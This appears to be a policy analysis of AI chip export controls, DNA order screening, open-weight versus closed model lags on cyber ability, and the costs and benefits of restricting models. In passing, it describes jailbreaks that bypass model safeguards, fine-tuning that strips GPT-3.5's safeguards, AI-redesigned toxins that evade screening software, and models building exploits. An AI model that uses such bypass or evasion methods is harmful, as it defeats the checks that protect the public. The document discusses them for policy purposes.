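China has meanwhile reduced its dependence on foreign chips. In November 2025 it ordered state-funded data centres to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, according to FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025). Such decoupling weakens a supplier's influence, and Sastry and colleagues had listed it among the risks of compute controls. Huawei's small output suggests that decoupling will take years, at least for the most advanced models.

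### Counting chips and identifying their users

Estimates of China's total computing power agree fairly well. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that figure estimated how much computing power the country's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million, but admitted that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to match.

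A country's total computing power does not show who is using the chips or why. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless cloud companies identify their customers. Malaysia has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, a figure that *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) takes from the country's trade minister. Nobody could hide that many buildings, but satellite pictures do not show who their customers are. Speedmatrix, for example, reportedly operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

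ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that some US senators want the Commerce Department to track chips so that nobody can divert them. One way is to time a signal between a chip and a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, too close to be in any large Chinese city. Such a check would make smuggling harder, but it wouldn't flag a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, because that chip is where it is supposed to be.

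### How the November 2026 rule reaches remote access

Renting chips was largely outside the controls until late 2026. Under the BIS opinions on cloud computing, a data centre could generally rent a Chinese company access to a chip that nobody could lawfully ship to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called this a path of least resistance for restricted companies.

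BIS changed this with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence for the chip itself, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It does not declare that renting out a chip is an export.

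The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Suppose a data centre in Europe rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company and wants to buy more. The supplier now needs a licence if it knows about the arrangement. The data centre would stay below the threshold if it rented out only 700 H100s, but would reach it with about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

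BIS closed several obvious gaps. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit. It also covers chips built into foreign-made products and later changes of use, such as an operator taking on a Chinese customer after buying the chips. The first American chip controls, in October 2022, were easier to get around. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and manufacturers could understate the speed of the connections between chips.

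Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The threat matters only to operators that will want more American chips, which is probably most of them, because chips go out of date quickly.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

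In the same document, BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091, a control on model weights that it had never enforced. It kept its controls on the chips that run the models.

This is a better way to control a remote service than the June order against Anthropic, which depended on a doubtful claim that answering a question exports a model. Nobody disputes that shipping a chip is an export. A cloud company can also investigate a few large customers more easily than Anthropic could check the nationality of millions of users. The law is not entirely settled, however. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, says the rule narrows the bureau's earlier position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. Congress is still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would regulate remote access directly.

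### Objections on enforcement and cost

Supporters see the rule as an overdue fix. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called it an important step in keeping chips out of the wrong hands.

Whether it does so depends on ownership checks. Data centres will have to investigate their clients' direct and indirect owners to make sure that none is a shell company with a Chinese parent (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). A determined buyer can add another layer of ownership. It could also rent fewer than 760 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Splitting the chips up this way would be bad for training one large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well enough for running many copies of a finished model.

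Enforcement has also been slow. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but the department did not put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist until November 2026. Malaysia then told data centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven, which could cut off their access to chips already in the country.

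BIS (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, so the bureau must enforce a complicated text it did not write. The bureau also needs help from foreign governments. The Commerce Department has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements. Such threats may secure cooperation, but they also put the United States in conflict with those governments.

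The rule may also be expensive for countries that have done nothing wrong. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa quotes a property consultant who said capital had not fled but expects projects that depend on Chinese customers to have trouble getting funding. An unnamed former project manager guessed that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-east Asia might never be built. The same person said that operators reserve more electricity than they may need to lock in the price, so some of this capacity might never have been built anyway.

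Singapore's local operators also have a complaint about fairness, because they need licences for chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can install there without a licence. The exemption simplifies enforcement, because American officials can more easily inspect and punish American companies. It also gives those companies a commercial advantage, which makes it harder to persuade other governments that the rule is only about security.

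### How quickly a compute threshold erodes

Even a perfectly enforced chip control would be much better at preventing training than at preventing use. Someone with leaked weights can skip training and run a one-terabyte model on a single server with eight H200s, which have the same processing speed as H100s. Such a server has about 1 per cent of the computing power at which the November rule applies.

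Training itself also keeps getting cheaper. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, a developer can reach the same ability a year later with a sixth of the computing operations. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the requirement after two years would be:

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴

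The table shows how long the training would take on 760 H100s, the most a data centre can provide to Chinese companies before the November rule applies. It assumes the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in total.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10.5 years |
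| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 21 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 18 days |

A cluster that is far too small today would therefore be adequate in two years, even without smuggling or better chips. The sixfold figure is an average over past models, and some improvements may help only at large scale. At a threefold rate, the requirement after two years would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and training would take about 14 months. The threshold would still become less effective, but officials would have more time to revise it.

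The newest evidence suggests that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is already too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The abandoned control on weights used that threshold, so it would have missed these models. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so officials could not have relied on them to determine which models were covered.

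Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but each reduction would cover more developers, most of whom are doing nothing dangerous. Sastry and colleagues also warn about specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, addressed this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold is reasonable for a small field but would be impractical for AI in general.

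The erosion does less damage to controls on the total supply of chips. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. A country with few chips is therefore likely to progress more slowly, even if no single model exceeds a threshold. This gives governments a reason to restrict chip sales to rival states, but these restrictions offer little protection against a small group that wants to use an existing model.

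### Screening DNA orders

Chip controls are meant to stop people from getting a capable model. A government can also assume that somebody will get one and control the physical inputs that person would still need.

The clearest example comes from biology, where many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. The customer submits a sequence, and the company's software compares it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, an employee checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or alert the authorities. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen orders this way since 2009.

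The check on DNA orders works the same way whether the customer got advice from a jailbroken hosted model, a stolen copy, an open-weight model or a textbook. It therefore covers models without safeguards and models that nobody has built yet. False alarms are also less of a problem than they are for the classifiers on a hosted model. A model provider has seconds to judge each of millions of requests, but a DNA order takes days to make and deliver, so a biologist can spend an hour reviewing a doubtful one.

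Screening has serious gaps. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that they had used simple disguises to obtain pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 36 of the 38 suppliers they tried. Most countries do not legally require suppliers to screen orders. An American framework issued in 2024 applied only to purchases made with federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Some laboratories also own benchtop machines that make DNA, so they may not need to order it. Manufacturers could build screening into these machines, but users would have more opportunity to tamper with it than with a supplier's screening.

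AI can also help a customer evade the check. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise their genes. The team worked with the software's developers on a fix before publishing, but the updated software still missed about 3 per cent of the redesigned versions that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic. Screening does not depend on which model gave the advice, but it has to keep up with what the best models can do.

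These are reasons to improve screening rather than abandon it. A rule requiring all suppliers to screen would burden only a fairly small industry, whereas similar protection through AI models would need the cooperation of every developer in the world.

### Other materials, and the lack of a checkpoint for cyberattacks

The same reasoning applies to other materials. Since 2021 the European Union has generally barred members of the public from buying concentrated forms of certain chemicals used in homemade explosives without a licence, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. A would-be bomber might get better instructions from an AI model than from an old manual but would still have to buy the chemicals. The same applies to thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas. The argument is stronger still for nuclear weapons, which require fissile material such as plutonium.

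| Harm | What the attacker still needs | Who can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Plant operators and inspectors | Measurement error at large plants |
| Chemical weapon | Precursor chemicals | Manufacturers and exporters | Small quantities |
| Engineered pathogen | DNA and a laboratory | DNA companies and laboratories | Suppliers that do not screen |
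| Cyberattack | A computer and a connection | No comparable supplier | No scarce material to control |

An attacker who uses a model to break into a network needs nothing that a supplier could usefully withhold. The model can write the attack code and run it if the attacker allows. Internet companies can block some malicious traffic, but they do not review each connection in advance the way a DNA company reviews an order, and much of an attacker's traffic looks ordinary.

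Criminals who want a ransom have to collect it, which gives investigators a chance to act after the attack. The American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers 75 bitcoin in 2021, and the FBI recovered most of it, but by then the company had shut down its pipeline for several days. Tracing payments would not have stopped NotPetya, which was built to destroy data rather than collect payments.

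Defenders can instead repair flaws in software before anybody exploits them. A repair protects against every attacker who relies on that flaw, whichever model they use, so in this respect it is as general as DNA screening. But a few dozen companies can screen most DNA orders, while millions of organisations have to install each repair. Many had not installed the relevant one when WannaCry spread.

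## Deciding how long a control is worth keeping

Organisations take months to repair flawed software, and a government or developer can give them some of that time by restricting a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. Someone then has to decide how long the restriction is worth keeping. Officials who control chemicals rarely feel much urgency about this decision, because their controls can stay useful for decades. Thiodiglycol makes mustard gas as well today as it did in the 1980s, and a state that cannot buy it still has to build a plant and find the raw materials to make it.

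A control on a model usually stays useful for a much shorter time. Other developers keep improving their models, partly because training gets cheaper every year, and eventually one of them publishes the weights of a model about as capable as the restricted one. After that, the restriction still burdens legitimate users but no longer keeps the ability from anyone who can run the published model.

### Foreign availability

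Export officials already have a test for this problem, called *foreign availability*, which means that a buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. Under the American regulations, officials check whether a foreign source offers an item of comparable quality, whether the buyer can actually obtain it, and whether the supply is large enough to make the American control ineffective.

A control on a physical good is often worth keeping because foreign makers can't supply enough of the good. If a weapons programme wants 200 precision lathes and the only foreign maker can spare 20 a year, the American control still slows the programme down. A single open-weight model, however, can supply every buyer in the world. A foreign hosted model is a weaker substitute, because its provider can refuse requests or close accounts. Whether a control on a model is worth keeping therefore depends almost entirely on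 the quality of open-weight alternatives and how soon one will be good enough.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Testers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that scored about as well as a new open-weight model, then counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are rough, and the likely ranges for GPT-5.5 (158 points, range 155 to 166) and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 (152 points, range 148 to 159) overlap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives an average lag of three months for October 2025 but about seven months for a later test of visual reasoning about furniture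 assembly.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has found longer lags. In April 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June, matched a closed model from December 2025 on overall ability and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the network attack. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released from January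 to September 2025.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, instead measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 matched it in January 2025, about 4.3 months later. The paper's most recent estimates of the lag are four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make open models look better than they are. On private benchmarks, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions private, and faults in the hosting can make the models look worse.

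The latest cyber estimate, from October 2026, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which examines GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Tester | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
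| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

All of these figures measure the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. An official who restricts a model today needs to know how long it will stay unmatched, and nobody can measure that until a substitute is available.

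Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026, is one completed case. AISI cautioned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. The restriction had therefore delayed wider access to this ability by about five months. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. Barry's estimate rates GLM-5.3 lower, because six to seven months before its August announcement is early 2026, before Mythos Preview was out. Both findings could be correct, since an index averages many skills and a model can catch up in one before the others.

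### Why the gap differs by capability

Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are different skills, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building exploits.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a wide exploit gap between Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and the best American models. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The American models reached it in 20 tasks on average. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The average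 understates the danger, because an attacker can also try ten times. However, the network was an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Knowledge seems to spread sooner than the ability to carry out long tasks. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Mythos Preview 93 per cent. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80 per cent. People may therefore already have a substitute that can explain published science, but may have to wait for one that can do days of engineering.

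None of the cyber results can be carried over to biological weapons. For biology, part of the difference between open and closed models is in their safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

### The comparison tests of June 2026

A developer can also test whether a substitute exists for a particular ability. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic ran such a test for the behaviour in Amazon's report of a Fable 5 jailbreak. Several weaker models found the same flaws, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit demonstration could reproduce it.

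Kimi K2.7 is the most important of these for an export control, because its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese and has published the weights of other Kimi models. The American models would not count as foreign sources, but they suggest that the jailbreak gave an attacker inside the United States little new. If Anthropic was right, controlling Fable 5 could not delay access to the behaviour described in the report.

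The government thought the danger was much greater. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Rozenshtein, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic was defending its own product and had tested only the reported examples. A broader jailbreak could have released abilities that Kimi K2.7 lacked.

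But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with cyber abilities comparable to Fable 5's. An attacker could have switched to one of them, so the order could delay access only to abilities that Fable 5 had and those models lacked.

### A rule for valuing delay

A simple formula combines the main considerations:

net benefit = (*h* − *c*)*L* + *G* − *F*

Here *h* is the harm the control averts each month, *c* is the legitimate value lost each month, and *L* is the number of months until a substitute appears. *G* is the lasting gain from defences that people build in the meantime, and *F* is the fixed cost of setting up the control.

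Suppose, with invented figures in millions of dollars, that *h* is 12, *c* is 8, *F* is 30 and a substitute appears after five months. If defenders make no use of the time, *G* is zero:

(12 − 8) × 5 + 0 − 30 = −10

If they use it to make repairs worth 60:

(12 − 8) × 5 + 60 − 30 = 50

The control is a waste of money in the first case but well worth having in the second. Without new defences, it would break even after 7.5 months (30 ÷ 4), so it would be worth having if the lag were eight months but not if it were four. For a chemical that stayed hard to get for 20 years, *L* would be 240, and the control would be worth 930 even if nobody built any defences.

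The most uncertain number is usually *h*, because much of it may come from a disaster that is unlikely in any given month. A one-in-10,000 monthly chance of $100 billion in damage counts as $10 million a month, while a one-in-1,000 chance counts as $100 million. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, and people who disagree about a control often differ mainly on *h*.

*G* depends on who keeps access. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders instead of withholding it from everyone, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. For its first two weeks, the June order took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well, so they could not use it to prepare.

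After a flaw is found, the repair adds to *G* only once people have installed it, and publishing it before then can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

The formula also gives officials a reason to set an end date. Once a full substitute is available, *h* falls to about zero but *c* continues, so the control in the example would lose $8 million a month. The US government kept its encryption controls long after foreign programmers could write good encryption. If a control lapsed after three months unless renewed, officials would have to check for substitutes, although frequent renewals would add to the cost.

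### Marginal risk and small increments

Supporters of open release apply the incremental-risk standard to publishing weights, usually calling it marginal risk. If an earlier open model gives an attacker the same help, withholding the new one protects nobody. It also deprives users of a model they could run privately, adapt to their own work and keep using even if the developer lost interest.

Gomes stresses the effect on poorer countries. He cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, so for many others a small open-weight model may be the best way to avoid depending on foreign providers. He also notes that closed weights do not guarantee safety. Researchers removed safeguards from the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's service, using as few as ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. OpenAI could at least restrict fine-tuning afterwards,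 which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, considers this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

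How long a control is worth keeping depends heavily on what counts as already available. A closed model with working safeguards is a poor substitute for an open one. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Publishing an ability that had existed only behind strong safeguards would therefore add real risk, even if the ability was not new.

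Critics also reply that small increments add up. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the expected harm from some kind of attack by 10 per cent. Every release might pass a test that compares it only with the previous one, but after eight releases the harm would have more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of 2025, would reveal the increase. But the eighth developer could complain that it was being blocked for risks that seven others had created, and blocking it would prevent only the last increment.

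Marginal risk is the better measure for a decision about one model, since nobody can withdraw the models already released. A fixed baseline is better for a rule that will bind many developers over several years, because such a rule could stop a whole series of releases. But it can do that only if it binds the leading open-weight developers, many of whom are in China.

### Chinese models in American companies

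American companies already use those developers' models. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP reported, after a joint investigation, that businesses from Silicon Valley startups to Fortune 500 companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

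The investigators examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant handled roughly 80,000 interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

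An American export control cannot affect this, because no American product leaves the country. There may also be no sale to investigate. The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Models are harder to trace than a Huawei radio on a mast, because a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products.

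The price difference can be large. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a control makes American models more expensive or less reliable, some customers will have an obvious alternative.

Three case studies do not show how common the practice is, and the chairmen were arguing for an American open-weight programme. An assistant that answers Airbnb guests is also weak evidence about dangerous abilities. The chairmen do claim that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, which fits Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3 better than it fits Barry's estimate of six to seven months.

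The chairmen also cite public reports that the attackers who broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Restrictions on American models would not have stopped them from using that tool.

Congress can still regulate use within the United States. The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" to identify the models inside a product. These rules could reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese developers, but they would not delay an attacker abroad.

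China has more power over how long American controls remain useful. The chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, a control on an American model might stay useful for longer, but anyone with a copy of GLM-5.3 or its predecessors could still use it.
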